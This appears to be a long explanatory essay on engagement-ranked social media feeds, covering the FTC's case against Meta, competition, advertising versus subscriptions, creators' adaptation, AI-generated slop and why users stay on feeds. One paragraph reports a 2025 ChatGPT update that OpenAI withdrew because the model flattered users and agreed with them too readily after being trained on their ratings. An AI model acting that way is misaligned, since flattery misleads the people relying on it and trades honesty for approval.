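The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because he found that people could easily switch to TikTok and YouTube. To decide this, he considered several measurements of where people go when an app becomes unavailable or more costly to use.

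| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| Researchers paid people $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram | Cut their use by about two thirds, and moved more time to YouTube than to any other app |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | Nine months later, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram (0% and 25% in a comparison group of countries) |
| Meta's apps went offline for several hours in 2021 | Moved more time to TikTok than to any other app |
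| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran the payment experiment and analysed the Indian ban. Meta had an interest in showing that it had many competitors, but the results agree with each other and with the deactivation experiments by Allcott and colleagues, in which people who quit Facebook or Instagram spent some of the freed time on similar apps.

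The measurements mostly show what happens when an app disappears, which is much more drastic than a change in its ranking. TikTok's rise is a better guide to gradual losses. By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok. Young adults had cut their time on Facebook by a quarter.

Meta responded by copying TikTok, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube introduced Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts.

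Reels cost Meta money at first because it carried fewer ads. TikTok estimated internally that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta accepted the loss to keep people spending time on its platforms, and planned to add more advertising later. It had done the same with its mobile app and with Stories, which are posts that disappear after a day. Its willingness to lose revenue in the short run is therefore not evidence that it would give up engagement.

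When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had the feature spent 48% more time on the app. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a more tempting feed and a more interesting one can lengthen visits equally, so the extra time alone doesn't show that users wanted Reels, though the court took such results as a sign of a company "giving its customers what they want". People with Reels also opened Instagram over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. This is some evidence that they valued Reels, because in the model, greater temptation alone would make the reflective self less willing to open the app. The evidence is weaker if people often open Instagram out of habit, and most of the extra time came from longer visits, which could reflect either temptation or interest.

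Another experiment described in the ruling casts some doubt on the idea that competition forces platforms to maximize engagement. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some users and lowered it by 20% for others, and time spent hardly changed in either group. The judge concluded that people didn't really want more of it. But the result also means that Facebook could have given people more of what they asked for with almost no loss of viewing time.

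Facebook may not have been able to go much further, because people now post less in public and share more in private messages. An internal Instagram presentation said the company was "running out" of posts by friends and family. The ruling attributes the shift to several causes, including smartphones, group chats and changing social norms. Returning to a feed of friends' posts would be harder now than ten years ago.

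### Is there too much competition or too little?

Cooper and Arnao, at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, argue that engagement ranking persists because competition is weak.

1. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so a few large companies dominate, and people stay with them even when they'd prefer another design.
2. These companies can't raise prices for users, who pay nothing, so they concentrate on what advertisers will pay for.
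3. They can therefore ignore alternatives that users might like better, such as ranking posts by predicted answers to surveys, or favouring posts that people on different sides approve of.

An obvious objection is that TikTok entered a supposedly closed market, took huge amounts of users' time from the incumbents, and led them to focus their feeds more on engagement. Cooper and Arnao answer that TikTok only found a better way to predict engagement, which helped advertisers much more than users. They compare the result to a market with many companies selling potato chips and hardly any salad bars.

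This explains why TikTok didn't improve the objective, but not why no company has won a large audience with a healthier feed. TikTok succeeded without first persuading people's friends to join, because its feed relied on videos by strangers. A company with a healthier feed of strangers' videos could try the same thing. If users would clearly prefer that feed, weak competition can't be the whole reason that none has succeeded.

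The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because companies can compete fiercely for users' time and hardly at all for anything else. Facebook's surveys fit this. Over the years, users gave the company lower ratings on whether it cares about them and is good for the world, but a Meta study found that such ratings had no consistent effect on posting, commenting, liking or advertising revenue. The FTC argued that unhappy users stayed because they had nowhere else to go. The judge replied that the ratings mostly followed news coverage of the company, which is plausible for questions about its reputation. Either way, Meta had little financial reason to improve the ratings.

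In economic theory, competition between platforms can make their services better or worse. In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim modelled companies that can make a service less valuable to join but harder to stop using. When attention is scarce, adding competitors can make every service worse, because each company tries harder to take time from the others. So breaking up Meta could push feeds to optimize harder for engagement if the new companies sold ads and competed for the same users' time. Competition would help more if users could compare how different feeds leave them feeling and switch easily between them.

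"Force" is also too strong a word for Meta's position. If its advertising revenue had been 10% lower in the third quarter of 2026 and its costs unchanged, it would still have made over $16 billion from operations before the legal charge. A smaller company such as Snap, which has often lost money, would be much less able to absorb such a loss. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and its plan to issue new non-voting shares would preserve that control. He could accept lower profits without fear of dismissal by other shareholders. But he couldn't control whether the loss stopped at 10%, since creators and advertisers might follow the users who left.

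### Would subscriptions change the objective?

Advertising can't be the only cause of engagement ranking, because subscription companies do something similar. Netflix sold no ads in 2015, when Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt published a paper on its recommender. They wrote that the company wanted to keep subscribers and had found that changes which increased viewing time also tended to improve retention. Cancellations are rare and slow to appear, so viewing time was a convenient substitute for retention in A/B tests.

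Still, a subscription company has a different reason to care about how long users stay. Suppose an advertising company earns a fixed amount for each item viewed, while a subscription company can charge at most what a visit is worth to the user. In the two-selves example, the more tempting feed and the more interesting one lengthened visits equally, but only the more interesting one made visits worth more, so only that change would let the subscription company charge more.

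The advertising company would replace the original feed with the more tempting one, but the subscription company would not. Both would prefer the more interesting feed to the original, though the advertising company gains nothing by choosing it over the tempting one. If making items more tempting also made them slightly more enjoyable, the subscription company would stop adding temptation once the value to users peaked, while the advertising company would continue until that value had fallen to zero.

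This makes subscriptions look better than they are, for two reasons. First, a company that charged users the full value of each visit would leave them no better off than if they had never joined, even though it had built a better product. Second, no company can observe that value directly. It sees who renews, so if it predicts renewals from viewing time, as Netflix did, it may still choose the tempting feed. Ichihashi and Kim similarly found that the ability to charge users can make a service less addictive, but doesn't necessarily do so.

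The economists Michael Spence and Bruce Owen argued in 1977 that television funded by advertising neglects programmes that a small audience loves, because advertisers pay for viewers' attention regardless of how much they enjoy the programme. Pay television reduces this bias but does not remove it, because it can charge devoted viewers more. The measure of engagement in Besbes and colleagues' model also fails to account for how much people enjoy the content.

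Platforms that sell advertising also have reasons to consider more than the current visit. In *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), Meta's analytics team described a test in which Facebook sent people far fewer notifications. They visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than before and were more satisfied. A company that had stopped the test after a few weeks would have rejected the change. Meta still judged the change partly by how much people used the app.

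Meta's experience with paid subscriptions is weak evidence about demand for feeds with a better objective. To satisfy European regulators, Meta offers versions of Facebook and Instagram without ads for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps. Fewer than one user in 10,000 accepted, according to the court. But the subscription only removed ads, which most people seem to mind very little, and the feed was still ranked for engagement.

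AI chatbots face some of the same incentives. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that the update had done well in A/B tests although some expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong. ChatGPT carried no ads then, so short-term approval was a poor proxy for what benefits users even without advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026, which gives it a more direct reason to want longer conversations, though it says that it doesn't optimize for time spent. Computing costs create the opposite incentive, because a reply costs much more to produce than another post in a feed, and OpenAI may lose money on a flat-fee subscriber who chats all day. The quick withdrawal shows that OpenAI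 could still reverse a popular change in 2025, but it had not yet built an advertising business that depended on keeping people in conversation.

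## How have publishers and creators adapted to engagement ranking?

Publishers, politicians, professional creators and ordinary users make most of the posts that platforms rank, and many of them watch closely which of their posts spread. If a ranking change makes angry posts spread further, some of these people will write more of them, and newcomers will copy whoever is succeeding. A company that later replaces its scoring formula has to fill its feeds from a pool of posts made for the old one. This could be a source of lock-in if the new objective performs worse with that pool than it would with a different one.

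An ordinary A/B test mostly misses these reactions. Changing the feeds of 1% of users barely affects what any creator earns, so creators have little reason to respond until the company launches the change for everyone. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before each of its two launches but a positive effect afterwards. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, though feedback within the recommender could also explain the difference. A better ranking objective might also look worse in a test than it would after creators adapted to it.

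### A model of clickbait and quality

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) modelled creators who can attract engagement either by improving quality, which users like, or by using tricks such as clickbait and insults, which users dislike but which take less effort.

1. Each creator makes one item and pays for its quality $q$ and its tricks $g$.
2. A user arrives. The platform rules out any item that would leave this user worse off than doing something else, and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement score.
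3. The creator of that item earns 1. The others earn nothing and don't recover their costs.

In one simple version of the model, an item with quality $q$ and $g$ units of tricks, such as clickbait, gets engagement $q + g$ and gives the user a benefit of $1 + q - g$. An item with no quality can contain one unit of tricks before users refuse it, and each further unit needs another unit of quality to offset it. A creator who wants more engagement than that must improve the item, so engagement ranking can reward quality, but the best items also contain the most tricks.

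The table solves this version for two creators.

| Ranking by | Cost of tricks (quality costs 1) | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Average benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tricks are free, engagement ranking produces as much quality as ranking by quality would, but the tricks cancel out the entire benefit to users. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then make no effort. When tricks cost money, quality falls because creators spend on tricks what they would otherwise have spent on quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula might improve quality by making it cheaper to learn which tricks work.

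These results assume that all users tolerate tricks equally well. If tolerance varies enough, creators target separate groups and invest less in quality, because each group is a smaller audience. Immorlica and colleagues proved that in some such cases a platform would get more engagement by ranking for quality than by ranking for engagement. They also found cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking leaves people better off than random recommendations do.

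The model's least realistic assumption is that users know an item's worth before they open it. People often discover that a headline was misleading only after clicking, when the platform has already counted the click. The real-world evidence for the model is also thin. In survey data from the Twitter audit, tweets whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more likes (a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed), and Immorlica and colleagues treat likes as a sign of quality. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may show only that anger attracts likes.

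### Political parties and publishers

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, saying this would bring friends and family closer. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes how political parties reacted, based on internal documents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and told Facebook's researchers that "you use what works". The researchers wrote that parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative" and led them into more extreme policy positions, according to CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them*.

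The Polish figure is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own behaviour. Around the 2019 European election, users shared negative messages from parties in twelve countries more than positive or neutral ones, which gave the parties an incentive to post them. The parties still posted fewer negative messages than positive or neutral ones, so the Polish party's shift may not have been typical.

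Publishers had already reorganized around Facebook once, when it was promoting video in the mid-2010s. Outlets such as Mic and Vocativ laid off writers to focus on video. Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had overstated how long people watched videos on average, and its 2018 ranking change favoured friends' posts over professional video.

BuzzFeed, which had built its business on posts that spread through social media, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness. Its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that a post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in the complaint, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of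 2018. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in an internal memo warning about the change's side effects.

Long-term changes in headlines fit the same pattern. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) examined about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. The headlines became longer, more negative and more like clickbait, even at high-quality outlets, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Publishers had a reason to use negative words, since *Negativity drives online news consumption* found that they increased clicks in experiments by the website Upworthy. But falling production costs or a general change in style could also have contributed, and editors would compete for clicks even without ranked feeds.

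### How likes teach people to express outrage

Ordinary users also adapt, usually without any strategy. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When people's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect is small, but politicians and other people with large followings can receive far more than double their usual response.

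This correlation alone can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. Over 30 rounds, participants chose which of two political tweets to post, and had an incentive to collect likes. They chose outraged tweets more often as they learned that those drew more likes. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to prefer those, which suggests that people can unlearn the habit if the rewards change.

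People may unlearn outrage most slowly in networks where it is most common. Among the real Twitter users, those in ideologically extreme networks responded less to likes, perhaps because they had already learned from their feeds how people in their network talk. The study measured what people wrote, not what they felt. It also didn't isolate the effect of ranking, which influences how many people see a post and can like it.

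### The income that depends on ranking

YouTube pays creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos and 45% of the revenue allocated to them for Shorts. YouTube says that more than 3 million creators belong to its revenue-sharing programme, and that it paid over $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies from 2022 to 2025, or about $25 billion a year. The yearly average is approximate because YouTube has attached the $100 billion total to different periods since first announcing it in September 2025, as PPC Land points out.

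These payments reinforce the ranking objective, because a video the recommender favours gets more views and earns more money. From February 2027, a channel will need 10 million views in 90 days to share in revenue from Shorts, a change YouTube says will reward creators who "drive conversation and engagement". New applicants for a share of advertising and subscription revenue will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. Someone who makes careful videos for a small audience may therefore earn nothing from ads.

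X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in 2023. At first it paid them for ads shown among the replies to their posts, so an author could profit from starting an argument. In late 2024 it switched to basing payments on engagement from its paying subscribers. Creators on every platform also sell sponsorships, whose price depends heavily on how many people the creator reaches. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, put American advertisers' spending on creators at about $37 billion in 2025.

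### What happened when Facebook withdrew from news

Facebook began reducing news and political content in its feeds in 2021 and reversed the policy in January 2025. Researchers can therefore check whether publishers' adaptations disappear once the ranking no longer rewards them.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by sports leagues and non-news companies rose by 78%. Facebook's user base hadn't shrunk, and people hadn't lost interest in news generally, so the ranking changes are the most likely cause.

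Publishers also lost readers on their own sites. On 792 news and media sites, Facebook's share of page views from search, social media and other outside sources fell from 30% in March 2018 to 7% in March 2024 (Majid, 2024, *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*). *Publisher traffic sources* (Tobitt, 2025) gives monthly visits from Facebook to a different group of 565 American and British sites.

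| Month | Visits from Facebook |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | 985 million |
| March 2020 (start of the pandemic) | 1.5 billion |
| December 2024 | 369 million |
| July 2025 | 475 million |

Publishers didn't simply return to their earlier practices. News organizations posted to Facebook at least as often as before, probably because posting a link takes almost no effort. A later ranking change couldn't reverse some of the losses, such as BuzzFeed closing its news division in 2023.

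After the reversal, traffic recovered only partly and very unevenly. Newsweek's visits from Facebook quadrupled in a year, according to Digiday's *Some news publishers see resurgence of Facebook referral traffic* (2025), while the Boston Globe and Dow Jones saw no increase, according to Maher's *Facebook Engagement Jumps for Media, But Monetization Is Elusive (for now)*. Publishers whose engagement grew often used formats that people can enjoy without leaving Facebook. NewsWhip's *Facebook engagement has exploded for news publishers in 2025* (2025) found that the most successful posts by the New York Times and Fox News were nearly all photos, while the British newspaper Metro did well with viral videos like those popular in Facebook's first video era. Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality news sources gained the most reactions, though the study's data end only weeks after the reversal.

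Another Facebook ranking change in April 2026 favoured videos by creators. Digitalbox, a British publisher that relies heavily on Facebook, blamed it for a 7% fall in revenue in the first half of the year and the loss of all its profit. The company is now investing heavily in original video, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Facebook algorithm change in April 'crushed' audience reach for Digitalbox*. Its publications are adapting to Facebook again, even though they have seen how quickly it can take away their audience. AI tools that answer readers' questions are also reducing visits to news sites.

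This episode is evidence against one version of lock-in. Publishers had built businesses around Facebook's ranking, but that didn't stop Facebook from demoting them, because it could replace news with posts that were already good at drawing engagement. Producers' adaptation is more likely to constrain a company that needs something they can't or won't supply.

### AI-generated posts

AI has made it much cheaper to produce videos and posts for ranked feeds. Critics call the low-quality results "AI slop". Kapwing, a video-editing software company, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels in late 2025 and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. These channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, according to *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026). That is about 0.5% of YouTube's average annual payments, so AI slop was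 then a minor part of what creators earned.

Kapwing estimated that AI slop made up over 20% of the videos YouTube recommended to new users. On a new TikTok account, the figure was 59%, according to *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026). These tests don't show what established users see, because a new account has no history for the recommender to use. The results also depend on what Kapwing counted as slop.

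*After One-Click Video* (2026) uses a toy model to explain how such videos could crowd out better ones. A platform shows each new video to a few trial viewers and promotes it if they respond well. Their response depends largely on the cover and the first three seconds, which a producer can optimize without making the rest good. If the amount of new content triples, the number of trial viewings stays fixed, and all the additional videos are just good enough to pass, only about 7% of videos in the top pool are good. Immorlica and colleagues' model instead implies that quality can improve when tricks become easier, because users in that model refuse bad items before engaging with them.

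YouTube has responded mainly by limiting which videos can earn money. In July 2026 it excluded three kinds of video from advertising income: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and ones in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！*, 2026). In December it also stopped paying for AI-generated music (Hutchinson, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026). These rules reduce the incentive to make slop for ad revenue, but they don't change which videos viewers click on, and they do little about people who post for political influence or to sell something else. Platforms also continue to promote their own AI tools to creators (Hutchinson, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, 2026).

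YouTube has also removed some channels, including 16 with a combined 4.7 billion views. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that the crackdown also penalizes people who make their own videos but never show their faces. YouTube is testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video seems like slop. The answers would give it a measure other than engagement, and producers couldn't score well on it with a good thumbnail and opening alone.

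In theory, a platform could use such a signal to change what people make. In one example from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the platform recommends only items above a quality threshold, so skilled creators do just enough work to reach it and less skilled ones drop out. The platform still has to measure quality well enough that meeting the standard is easier than faking it, which is difficult when AI can imitate most visible signs of effort.

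## Why do users stay on feeds that many of them regret using?

Publishers and creators stay on ranked feeds because they need an audience. Most users earn nothing by scrolling, yet many keep doing it even though they say they do it too much. They may enjoy the feed, open it out of habit, lack the self-control to stop, or stay because everyone else is there. Most people probably stay for a mix of these reasons, but each would lead them to respond differently to a better alternative.

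| Reason for staying | Response to a better feed in the same app | Response to a better app that friends don't use | Response to a limit on tomorrow's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Switches | Switches | Declines |
| Habit | Switches slowly, then stays | Switches slowly, then stays | Declines |
| Lack of self-control | Chooses it for tomorrow, but slips back if the old feed is one tap away | Installs it, but keeps opening the old app | Accepts, and may pay for it |
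| Everyone else is there | Switches | Stays, or uses both | Declines unless friends accept too |

Of the reasons users stay, the network effect best fits the idea of lock-in. A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, so users give up more by leaving as others join. Habit fits less well, because people can break a habit without anyone else's cooperation, and enjoyment doesn't fit at all.

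### Paying people to use their phones less

The best evidence on habit and self-control comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

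To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. The group used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks, and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit matters, because people who used the apps purely for enjoyment should have returned to their normal use at once. However, about two thirds of the reduction disappeared soon after the payments ended.

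Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, but hardly acted on it. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Cutting down during those three weeks would have made the paid weeks easier, but participants did so only about 12% as much as a careful planner would have.

### Limits that people set for themselves

To test self-control, Allcott and colleagues let a random group set daily time limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they were tempted, and most couldn't override it immediately. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one, according to a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), and 78% were still using binding limits in the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three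 weeks.

Someone who simply enjoys a feed has no reason to pay for a lock on it, so the result is stronger evidence of regret than a survey, where people may say they use their phones too much because that sounds responsible.

The two-selves model assumes that the reflective self foresees how long it will be stuck, and people in the experiment came fairly close to doing so. The control group underestimated its use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, though the researchers had first reminded everyone of their recent use.

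Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the measured effect of the limits because using an app today strengthens the habit of using it later. A rough calculation shows how the habit adds up. In the payment experiment, each minute cut in one three-week period led to a cut of 0.34 minutes in the next period (19/56) and 0.21 in the one after (12/56). If these later effects kept shrinking at the same rate, a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to

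$$22 \times (1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + \dots) \approx 42 \text{ minutes},$$

which is close to the full model's 48.

The 31% is therefore partly an extrapolation. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks instead of growing, perhaps because people lost some motivation. But the model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and the estimate would be higher if they didn't.

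People also differed widely. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Egypt Independent describes a 2019 Meta survey in which about 3% of American Facebook users had "problematic use", meaning they felt a lack of control and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships. That figure is compatible with the 31%, which measures unwanted minutes rather than the number of people with serious problems.

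People who overuse the apps may still be better off with them than without them. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to consumers run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. But those value estimates typically rest on how much people would have to be paid to give up an app while everyone else keeps it.

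### What students would pay for everyone to leave

The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth think this method can badly overstate a platform's value. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked users of each app three questions:

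1. How much money would you want for deactivating your account while other students keep theirs?
2. How much would you want if we also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate?
3. Would you like all participating students, including you, to deactivate, and how much would you pay, or want, for that to happen?

The table gives the average answers from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

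| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Money wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Money wanted when others get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Money offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for the whole campus, themselves included, to be without the app. These answers are consistent because they compare the present with different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the user, the present, in which everyone uses it, is worth −$24. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79, because the user loses the app while everyone else stays on it. The user therefore keeps scrolling while wishing that TikTok would go away. For Instagram, the present is worth −$6 and quitting alone −$53.

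Fear of missing out was the most common reason these reluctant users gave for staying, and the main one for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Most students who didn't use TikTok would also pay to make it disappear, which suggests its popularity harms them. Bursztyn and colleagues found no such trap for map apps. Only 5% of students wanted to live without those, so the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of apps.

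Answers to the second question complicate this explanation. If other students were the main reason people stay on TikTok, the payment students wanted for leaving should have dropped sharply when the others might leave too. It fell by only 29%, and by 21% for Instagram. Students may have expected many others to stay, and they also follow people outside their university. But if the answers are right, many students want everyone to quit and would still prefer to keep their own accounts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. An agreement to leave would tend to fail unless something enforced it.

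The exact dollar figures are uncertain for several reasons. According to a 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have been more attached to the apps. The researchers promised a mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at 45%. The registry entry by Bursztyn (2025) describes the surveys as hypothetical valuations, with a lottery to choose who would actually deactivate. People may offer more for an outcome they don't expect to pay for.

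The study's two measures also differ on which app is the worse trap. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. Some of the researchers also founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Many TikTok users probably do feel trapped, even if $24 is the wrong amount. The Instagram average is so close to zero that its sign is uncertain.

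The students were also valuing whole apps rather than ranking objectives, but the trap can still explain why a company loses so few users when it ranks posts in a way they dislike. Companies can also strengthen the trap by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts.

### Optional settings and defaults

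Users who dislike a feed can sometimes change it without leaving the platform their friends use. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed in 2023, but the participants may not have been typical of X's users. According to the European Commission, very large platforms in the EU must let people turn off personalized recommendations. There seem to be no good public figures on how many people do.

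The evidence on breaks is better. In 2021 Instagram introduced "Take a Break", which suggested a pause after a long stretch of scrolling, but teenagers had to switch it on. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in 2026 that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned it on and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Its use was 1.8% at one point, according to an internal document cited in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri had told the public that over 90% of the teenagers who set the reminder kept it, without mentioning how few had set it.

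The share who set limits in the 2020 experiment was much higher, at 89%, but those people had volunteered for a study of phone use, and its surveys guided them through choosing their limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the same tool would have had a smaller effect without this help. Low take-up of a setting therefore doesn't show that users are happy with their feeds, since many may never find it or never get round to changing it.

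Volichenko's team wanted to turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. This is one former employee's account, but if it is accurate, Meta kept a safety tool optional partly because it feared that turning it on by default would lower engagement. That is much more relevant to lock-in than teenagers' failure to find the setting.

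Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers in late 2024, after dozens of states had sued it. Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions. But anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to remove them, so the figure overstates how many would keep them by choice.

A default may also achieve little if people can easily dismiss it. TikTok set a prompt to appear by default after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In its tests, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to a Kentucky complaint described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The complaint alleges that TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. Internal documents cited in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) show that TikTok judged the prompt by whether media coverage of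 it improved public trust.

The prompt cut use by 1.4%, while the limits in the 2020 experiment cut it by 16%. The participants differed in age and motivation, but the tools were also different, since most people in the experiment couldn't dismiss a limit right away. Apple's and Google's built-in time limits usually let users override them immediately.

### When users do leave

Network effects can also work in reverse, because each person who leaves makes a service less useful to those who remain. MySpace was the largest social network of the mid-2000s. News Corp bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011, after Facebook had overtaken it. But most people hadn't joined any social network when Facebook began, so it could grow by signing up newcomers. Rivals today depend much more on people who already have accounts elsewhere.

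TikTok's rise shows that users will move to a more engaging feed even if their friends don't, but it doesn't show whether they would move to one that was better for them.

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 set off a more deliberate departure. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) studied nearly 20,000 Twitter users who listed an account on Mastodon, a non-commercial network of independently run servers. About three quarters of them had joined Mastodon in the four weeks around the purchase. They mostly kept using both networks and rebuilt only some of their Twitter connections on Mastodon. Those who joined after the purchase averaged about 15 links to others in the group on Twitter, but only 9 on Mastodon.

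The move to Bluesky was larger. Bluesky grew from 3 million users at its public launch in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) followed 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts and found that 18% had joined Bluesky by the end of 2024. By early 2025, 18.6% of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who didn't join.

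For every 1,000 academics, about 180 joined Bluesky, but only about 33 of them deleted X. About 94 others deleted X without joining Bluesky. Some of those may have gone to other networks, but others probably decided they didn't need a replacement.

Contacts clearly influenced academics' decisions to move to Bluesky. To separate this influence from the effect of similar people reacting to the same news, Quelle and colleagues used Brazil's suspension of X in August 2024, which pushed Brazilian academics towards Bluesky for reasons unrelated to their foreign contacts. They also compared users whose contacts had moved with similar users whose contacts hadn't. An academic's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and was nearly back to normal within a week. One contact was usually enough, and the heaviest X users were more likely to join than light users, although they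 had more to lose on X.

Quelle and colleagues conclude that academics were keeping their options open rather than remaining locked in. That seems too optimistic, because opening a second account takes little effort and gives up nothing on the first. It is therefore weak evidence that people could leave without losing much. Most movers kept their X accounts, as one would expect if their audience was still there.

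These departures also had little to do with engagement ranking. People moved to Mastodon in response to Twitter's new owner, and the biggest wave of academics joined Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Academics who had posted about political topics were more likely to move. Academics who quickly found their old contacts on Bluesky stayed active there longer, which suggests that rivals would keep more users if people could bring their connections.

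## What happened when companies changed their own ranking objectives?

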